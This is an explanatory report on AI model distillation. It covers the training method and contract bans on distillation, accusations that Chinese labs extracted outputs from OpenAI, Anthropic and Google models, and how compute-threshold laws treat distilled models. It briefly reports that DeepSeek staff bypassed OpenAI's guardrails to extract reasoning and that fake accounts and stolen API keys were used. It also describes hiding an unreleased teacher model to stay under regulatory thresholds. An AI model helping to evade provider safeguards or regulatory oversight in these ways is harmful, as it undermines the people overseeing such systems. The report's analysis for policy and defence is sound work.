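# Distillation in AI governance: terms of service, the DeepSeek dispute, compute thresholds and export controls

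## How distillation works and the contract terms that restrict it

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run and keep much of the original's ability. A developer who can query a rival's model can also distill it, gaining part of its ability without paying the full cost of building it. Companies that paid to build the original models object to this. The dispute became widely known in January 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models.

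Distillation also matters for government policy. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which they presume a model to be powerful and impose duties on its developer. US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China in order to hold back Chinese work on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Both policies are based on the idea that a model's ability comes from compute. Distillation weakens that link, by an amount that depends on what a student model can learn from its teacher.

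### From probabilities to plain text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The problem they addressed was that the best models were too large to serve to millions of users. They started from the fact that an image classifier gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Those ratios carry information about how the model generalises that is missing from a bare label ("car").

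To pass this information on, the teacher first computes a raw score zᵢ for each possible answer i. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities become large enough to affect training. The student trains at the same high temperature to match the teacher's probabilities, then runs at a temperature of 1 after training. When the correct labels are available, it helps to add a second, lower-weighted objective that rewards the student for predicting them.

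In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's probabilities reduced its errors to 74. Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

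A customer of a closed model cannot do this, because the provider keeps the weights and returns text with at most a few of the probabilities behind it. The customer can still use output-only distillation, which relies on the generated text alone. The distiller writes a large set of prompts, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones (easy in mathematics, where a program can check the final result) and trains the student to predict the remaining text word by word. Each word is a single draw from the teacher's distribution, so each example teaches less than the full distribution would, and the distiller compensates by using more examples. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, help a great deal because the student also learns the steps that led to the answer. Providers often hide traces for that reason.

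The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek's own. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when its final answer is right. The company then used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. These students were open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. The scores are percentages correct on a single attempt.

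| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

These results are from early 2025, and current models score far higher, so the gap between the two columns is more interesting than the absolute scores. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so no other company's terms restricted its use of the outputs. But the method needed only text, and an outsider with access to R1's full traces could have used it too.

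The results in the table depend on more than distillation. The students started from capable base models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained at great expense, and distillation added a skill to them. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making R1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3 but lost to it on science questions and programming, which suggests that it had picked up a fairly narrow skill. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

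### The clauses

The large providers of closed models use their terms of service, the contract a user accepts to use the model, to try to stop competitors from doing this. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force for individual users since 1 January 2026, prohibit using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A separate item bars extracting output automatically. OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain the same ban on competing models, and its services agreement for business customers qualifies the ban with the words "except for a Permitted Exception".

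Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". The full clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, exempts anything Anthropic has "expressly approved" and also forbids helping a third party to do the same. These terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Anthropic's wording for consumers is looser and probably broader, listing the training of "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" under competing products. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services", and the clause contains no exception. In 2024 Google also prohibited attempts to extract or replicate "the underlying models", and a later version extended this ban to any component of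 the service, including the underlying data.

None of these clauses defines "compete" precisely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models, so almost any capable chatbot competes with them. A hospital's private classifier presumably does not, but much ordinary commercial work falls between these two cases.

Other developers allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the material, and expressly permits distillation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collected clauses from eight providers, including Meta's Llama 2 licence, which banned using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and asked instead that derivative models carry "Llama" at the start of their names. Open weights do not guarantee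 permission to distil. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but prohibited using its outputs to build other foundation models.

### Whether the clauses bind

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that US courts would enforce the restrictions, and they think the clauses against competition are the weakest.

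A provider cannot sue a distiller under copyright law for copying a chatbot's answers, so it has to sue for breach of contract. American copyright law requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced from a prompt alone. If anyone owns a chatbot's answer, it is the user whose prompt was creative enough to count as authorship. OpenAI also assigns to the user all its rights in the output, "if any", and Anthropic does much the same for its commercial customers.

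Most US courts accept online terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them, and ticking a box at sign-up is enough. But preemption can still block a claim for breach of those terms. Under this rule, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract law is state law, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how the rule applies to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, enforced a licence that came inside a software box. It reasoned that a contract binds only the parties to it, while copyright applies to everyone. In 2022 the Second Circuit, in New York, held that copyright law displaced a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, but complained that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms.

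Henderson and Lemley call that case "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation". This seems to me an overstatement in only one respect, but it is the one that matters most to a provider's lawyer. Google displayed the transcriptions word for word, whereas a student model trained on a million answers does not normally republish them.

A provider could argue that its clause restricts using outputs to build a rival, not copying them. Henderson and Lemley also acknowledge in a footnote that no court has decided whether text without a human author falls within the field that copyright law occupies. If it does not, this form of preemption may not apply to it. They expect that such text does fall within the field, since courts have displaced private claims over facts, which also have no human author.

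A 2024 ruling from San Francisco may matter more. Bright Data had scraped public posts from the social network X and sold them, and X sued under its terms. Judge William Alsup found that federal copyright law preempted the claims because they would obstruct the purposes of Congress. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, and its terms would have cancelled the public's right of fair use and restricted material that copyright leaves open. He objected to a "massive regime of adhesive terms", which he distinguished from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on distillation fails on all of these grounds. OpenAI's terms require court disputes to be heard in San Francisco, so a federal claim would go to the district where Alsup ruled, although his decision would not bind the other judges there.

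Even if a court enforced the clause, it would bind only those who had accepted it. Users post chatbot answers online and researchers publish datasets of them, which a developer can download without accepting the provider's terms. The provider might have a claim against the person who first collected the answers, but that person may be a student or a small reseller with no money.

Even against the right defendant, a provider's remedies are weak. A provider that disclaims ownership of its output will struggle to quantify its losses. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration, with an exception for court orders to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". An order to stop querying the model adds little to what OpenAI can do by closing the account. An order taking the finished student model off the market would help OpenAI more, but it would be unprecedented. If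 the student belongs to a company in China, OpenAI would also have to find assets it could seize to enforce a judgment from a San Francisco court.

Henderson and Lemley think it quite possible that courts, especially those that follow *ProCD*, would enforce some of the terms against a user who had actually agreed to them. A provider would have its strongest case against a laboratory that opened its own account, ticked the box to accept the terms and trained a rival model on the answers.

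### Fraud, secrets and the missing lawsuit

Providers now allege conduct that goes well beyond breach of contract. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A further accusation in September added stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the credentials software uses to log in to a paid service. The source for the September details is weak, because ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) is an aggregator's digest of a news report. If the allegations are true, however, they give providers legal options that ordinary distillation does not.

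The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the federal law against hacking. Companies used to invoke it against people who broke a website's terms, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Since then, a user with lawful access does not break the Act merely by misusing what they find. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not violate it. Someone who logs in with a stolen key may violate it, because they never had access of their own. Fake accounts are harder to classify because the provider did grant access, but to a customer who had lied about who they were.

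Trade secret law has so far not been preempted, but it is hard to apply to distillation. Providers sell their models' answers to the public, so those answers are hard to call secret, and both state and federal law permit reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning traces are easier to claim as secrets because the provider withholds them. The federal statute also counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a case about fake accounts and extracted traces would be considerably stronger than one about ordinary answers.

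The remaining legal options look weak. In California, a claim of trespass against a computer requires damage to the machine. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office's position is that getting around a model's guardrails is not circumvention. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein held in December 2025 that a crawler does not violate this ban by ignoring robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should avoid. OpenAI was the defendant and won that point, so it would have trouble arguing that a posted prohibition amounts to a lock.

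Bans on distillation remain largely untested. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no provider had gone further than suspending accounts, although developers had been openly publishing models trained on OpenAI's outputs since 2023. Two years later, no court is known to have ruled on whether such a ban is binding, and no provider appears to have sued over one.

In the nearest case, Fastcase licensed its case law database to Alexi, a legal research company, and later sued it for allegedly using the data to train a competing AI product, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Fastcase claimed breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and violations of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and unfair competition statute. Proskauer reports that Alexi said its use was consistent with the agreement. A win for Fastcase would help model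 providers less than it might seem to, because a licence signed by two companies for a stated purpose is close to the situation Alsup distinguished from mass-market terms.

### The charge of inconsistency

Providers who complain of distillation built their own models on other people's work, mostly without asking permission. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 100 copyright suits against AI companies by 3 April 2026. In one suit, described in Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley seek nearly $50 million from Anthropic over the use of their lyrics. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in defending such training as fair use while forbidding others to train on a model's outputs.

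Providers can reasonably reply that fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, whereas a distiller's offence is breaking a contract, so a company can consistently claim fair use for its own training and sue distillers for breach. Courts have given the fair use defence some support. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in June 2025 one federal judge in San Francisco found Anthropic's training on copyrighted books to be fair use, and another, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta. Providers can add that a distiller aims to replace the product it copies from, while a language model does not replace a novel. Competition of that kind counted against Ross, which used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a rival research tool. The Decoder reported that market impact was central to the court's rejection of Ross's fair use defence, though the court limited its ruling to non-generative AI.

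This reply is weaker than it looks. Many of the websites that AI companies scraped also had terms of service, which the companies may have broken. Authors also say that AI models compete with them. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had brought too little evidence that its AI would dilute the market for their books, but he said that training on copyrighted work without permission would be unlawful in "many circumstances".

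Judge Alsup, who sided with Anthropic, had ruled against X the year before. Together, his two decisions are unfavorable to a provider that wants to sue, because they hold that training on other people's text can be fair use and that a company cannot use mass-market terms to forbid fair use of text it does not own. Henderson and Lemley suspect that providers stay out of court partly because a broad preemption rule would protect their own scraping, and suing a distiller would oblige them to argue against that rule.

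## The accusation against DeepSeek and the evidence since, 2025 to 2026

No provider appears to have sued a distiller, so no court has examined the evidence that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The accusers have instead given it to journalists, congressional committees and security agencies, usually in summary and without the underlying records. There is far more evidence now than in January 2025, when the public had little beyond OpenAI's own claims.

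### The first accusation

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the US stock market fell sharply. R1 was free to download and reasoned step by step like OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out only in December. Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled an American model had been circulating since the company released V3, the model it later turned into R1.

At the end of January OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence", but he was referring to OpenAI's evidence, so he was not a second source. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that Sacks did not describe the evidence and OpenAI declined to give details. OpenAI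 told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, only that Chinese companies and others were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models. Outsiders could not check any of these claims, and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI itself might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan congressional panel that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, published the first details in *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled leading American models in breach of their terms of service. It based this judgment on meetings with American industry leaders, who told it they had "high confidence", and on a written statement from OpenAI.

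According to that statement, DeepSeek employees had bypassed the guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI could see this kind of activity in its own records, but the committee printed only the conclusions, not the records. OpenAI added that R1's reasoning structures and phrase patterns resembled those of its own models. This is weaker evidence, because a model can pick up ChatGPT's phrasing from web pages. Outsiders also could not fully repeat the comparison, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users.

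The committee was inconsistent about how much it had established. Its summary describes "unlawful" distillation and stealing, while the relevant chapter's heading refers to "Potential Unauthorized Distillation". The second phrase fits the evidence better, especially as it is doubtful that the terms of service are enforceable.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the updated *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also said it had trained V3-Base, the version of V3 before any fine-tuning, only on "plain web pages and e-books" and had used no synthetic data.

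DeepSeek conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. The company said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining. If this account is complete, DeepSeek probably broke no contract with OpenAI.

The stronger part of DeepSeek's defence is the training method, which other laboratories can try. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1 trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples at this stage. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself was also trained from V3-Base, but in several stages, some of which used example answers, and it scored 79.8%. V3-Base could therefore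 become almost as good at competition mathematics without those examples. The gap was much wider on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test, where R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%. If R1's examples included outputs from OpenAI's models, the mathematics did not depend on them, but they could have contributed a good deal to other skills.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' replication attempts suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without those examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

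That is a fair verdict, but DeepSeek did not release its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* says the company explained how it generated some synthetic data but did not fully disclose the data used to get from V3 to R1. DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3-Base had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began, through the mathematics and code in its pretraining data. It said this helped the model propose plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from. Some of those traces may have come from OpenAI's models via the web, but nobody outside the company can tell how many without the data.

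DeepSeek also does not appear to have answered OpenAI's claim about grading and filtering. Its published recipe uses fixed rules to check reasoning problems and DeepSeek's own V3 to compare general responses. This leaves no obvious role for an outside grader, but employees could have used one in other work.

### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo alleging that DeepSeek was still distilling its models, now to train R1's successor. In the memo, OpenAI complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Bloomberg, in Taipei Times, 2026). An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were involved, and OpenAI said the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all describe distillers who hid their identity and location behind false accounts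 and resellers.

John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, responded that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models, "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". His committee had called the claim about DeepSeek highly likely, not certain, and the new memo mainly concerned later conduct.

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account any company has given. The company accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Many of the exchanges targeted "agentic" abilities, which a model needs to carry out a long task with software tools.

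| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
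| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; coordinating tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It had also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is much better evidence than a resemblance between two models' prose. But Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the logs, only one sample prompt that it described as an approximation of the real ones. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for export controls.

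The MiniMax case is the most informative because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch, the volume of traffic, the repetitive prompts and the match to MiniMax's release plans together make an innocent explanation hard to believe, even though an ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model.

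DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges were also few compared with the 800,000 samples it generated with R1 to train its own small models. But the count could understate their value. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model, which scores a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so the student can learn from the teacher's judgement without copying its text. OpenAI had described much the same practice to the House committee in 2025, when it said DeepSeek was using OpenAI's models as graders.

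Google also reported distillation that February. It cited one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a national security publication.

Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in a letter dated 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters, which had seen the letter, reported that the operators made more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is well above the combined figure for the three companies in February. The report does not give the grounds for the attribution, and "affiliated with" is a looser description than a match to particular researchers.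 Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

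The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used. DeepSeek's list includes four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok 4. The agencies said that DeepSeek had used these models to generate synthetic data for models including R1. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about six months after R1 came out, so at least part of the list must concern later work. For Moonshot, the agencies listed 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. In June, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5.

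The advisory appears to directly contradict DeepSeek's statement that V3-Base used no synthetic data and that R1 did not copy OpenAI's reasoning. It is hard to know how much weight to give the advisory as independent evidence, because the American companies hold the access logs and the agencies presumably relied on those companies for much of their evidence. The agencies may also have their own intelligence, which outsiders cannot assess.

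The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They therefore did not allege that Beijing had ordered the campaigns, and said only that it likely knew of them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

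Among other measures, the agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Providers would inform legitimate researchers but not the suspects. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing. This objection is serious because distillers' questions look ordinary and providers identify distillation by statistical patterns. An engineer who relies on a subtly wrong answer could suffer real harm, whereas one whose account is closed can at least appeal or go elsewhere.

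Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, had warned in her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity. Anthropic had said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful to distillers without degrading the service for legitimate customers, but it did not explain how.

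### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies also said that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data acquired through malicious distillation.

The $5.576 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and refers to V3, not R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of the cost was for pretraining; fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together cost about $10,000. Training R1 added $294,000, which DeepSeek first disclosed with the *Nature* paper.

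DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". Its breakdown also has no entry for training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. The figure is based on the price of renting chips, so it doesn't show what the company spent on hardware. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, while the House committee cited an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000.

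So the agencies are right that the figure omits any spending on distilled data, but it also omits almost everything else except the final training run. It therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether DeepSeek used such data. If DeepSeek did, the queries may have cost it fairly little. It would have saved more by not having to develop the teacher model, a cost that would not appear in the accounts for any student model's training run.

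### What Chinese researchers have published

Reuters looked for evidence that did not depend on the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found several cases in which researchers named the American model they had used. AsiaOne published the findings on 17 November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

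In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported training a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1. The team selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. OpenAI was hiding o1's full reasoning at the time, so the team used what o1 returned to users. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on more advanced providers.

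Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described a narrower use, in which GPT-4o wrote plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents and a small model learned to do the same. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

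These papers are public, and the researchers had no evident reason to claim falsely that their work relied on OpenAI. They wrote openly about the method and seem to have regarded it as normal. Chinese officials took a similar position in July 2026, when US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu. According to a US official, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

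The papers, however, describe research projects that used a few thousand answers, while the advisory describes a campaign of millions of exchanges. None of the published cases involves R1 or Moonshot's Kimi models. The papers make it more believable that Chinese companies would distil American models, but they cannot show that DeepSeek did so.

### From a query to a trained model

A provider's logs can show which questions an account asked and which answers it received. Identifying the company behind the account requires inference, which can be strong when the metadata leads to particular employees. The logs end when the provider sends the answers, so they cannot show whether the customer trained a model on them or how much that improved the model.

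To measure that improvement, someone would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without the teacher's answers. DeepSeek could do something close to this when it tested distillation against reinforcement learning on Qwen, because it controlled both the teacher and the student. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot run the experiment on R1 or Kimi without the rest of the training data. Replications of R1 can show that DeepSeek's recipe works without OpenAI's reasoning traces, but they cannot show that DeepSeek did not use them.

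The public evidence therefore firmly supports the conclusion that Chinese companies distilled American models, but it is much less clear how much this helped them. Toner told the Senate there was "strong evidence" of such distillation and that the scale of the companies' efforts suggested they gained at least some benefit, though she thought the size of that benefit was unclear from public information. DeepSeek could considerably reduce the uncertainty about R1 by releasing the data it used after pretraining.

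## How laws with compute thresholds have treated distilled models, 2023 to 2026

Legislators have had to write rules for AI models without knowing how much a distilled model gains from its teacher. Most have based their rules on training compute, which is easier to establish, and set thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A distilled model can stay below either threshold. In June 2025, New York passed a clause intended to cover distilled models, then removed it nine months later.

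### Why laws count compute

A model's performance improves fairly predictably as its developers increase its parameters, its data and therefore its compute. For a standard language model, the compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

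Developers have to reserve chips before training starts, so they know early whether a model will cross a compute threshold, and regulators can be told before anyone uses the model. Capability tests come later and are harder to standardise. The European Commission judged benchmarks "still too immature" to classify models reliably in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). It also wanted a test that small companies could easily apply to themselves, and described compute as an imperfect proxy for ability but the best one available for legal certainty.

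Distillation complicates compute thresholds because D, the number of training tokens, doesn't reflect where the tokens came from. Training on a page of a frontier model's reasoning takes as much compute as training on a page of forum posts, though the student may learn far more from the reasoning. That extra value comes from compute the developer used earlier to train the teacher, which isn't counted in the student's total.

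### Two ways under the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) described how a developer could exploit this. A company with a model just below the threshold could distill it into a better one instead of training a larger model. This would be difficult, because the teacher doesn't yet have the abilities the company wants. The company could also train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below. That plan is more plausible, since the "incognito" teacher does have the abilities. Whether it would work depends on how carefully regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models.

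Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to about ten. Their evidence includes Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT that used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. In one reinforcement learning experiment they cite, an agent with teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another, reusing earlier agents cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the old agent, but only two to five when the aim was to surpass it.

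The tenfold figure is shaky because several of the comparisons behind it set a student's size or compute against its teacher's, rather than measuring the saving at equal ability. The paper's best comparison is between language models trained with and without a teacher. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The models are also small and old, mostly from 2018 to 2023, and none learned from the long traces of a modern reasoning model. Savings on mathematics may now be much larger, judging by how well the models distilled from R1 did. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments they drew on weren't designed to measure savings.

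They propose two remedies. A law could apply to any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. They argue that regulators could cope, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2024. But they concede that distillation takes few enough resources for the number to grow quickly. For example, a team of six built Orca, a distilled model.

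### The 2023 executive order and California's vetoed bill

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not address distillation, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out. No known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

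California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone somewhat further by covering modified copies of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos think this could have included distillation. That reading seems a stretch for output-only distillation, because a student model trained only on a teacher's text contains none of the teacher's weights and is hard to call a copy.

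A May 2024 draft also covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A strong distilled model might have met that test, but the final bill omitted it. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

### The EU's accounting rules

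The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that the Act does not address distillation. However, one recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) includes "synthetic data generation" in the compute total, and output-only distillation begins with generating synthetic data.

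The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explain how to count a model's training compute. If a model trains on synthetic data that isn't public, such as a teacher model's answers, the provider must count the compute used to generate that data, including any answers it discarded. If the student model starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts too. But the provider can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which the guidelines describe as "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".

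The law firm DLA Piper described the rule the other way round in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), writing that the compute used to create the original model must be taken into account for distilled versions. The annex to the guidelines contradicts this, but another passage gives it some support. In that passage, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If a company distills its own systemic-risk model, the student may therefore inherit the parent's status. The guidelines don't settle what happens if the student had its own pretraining run.

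The annex does not distinguish between a provider's own teacher model and a rival's. As worded, it would require a company that trained on Claude's answers to count the compute Anthropic used to generate them, without knowing how large Claude is. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. A distiller who had broken Anthropic's terms would also have an obvious reason to leave that compute out.

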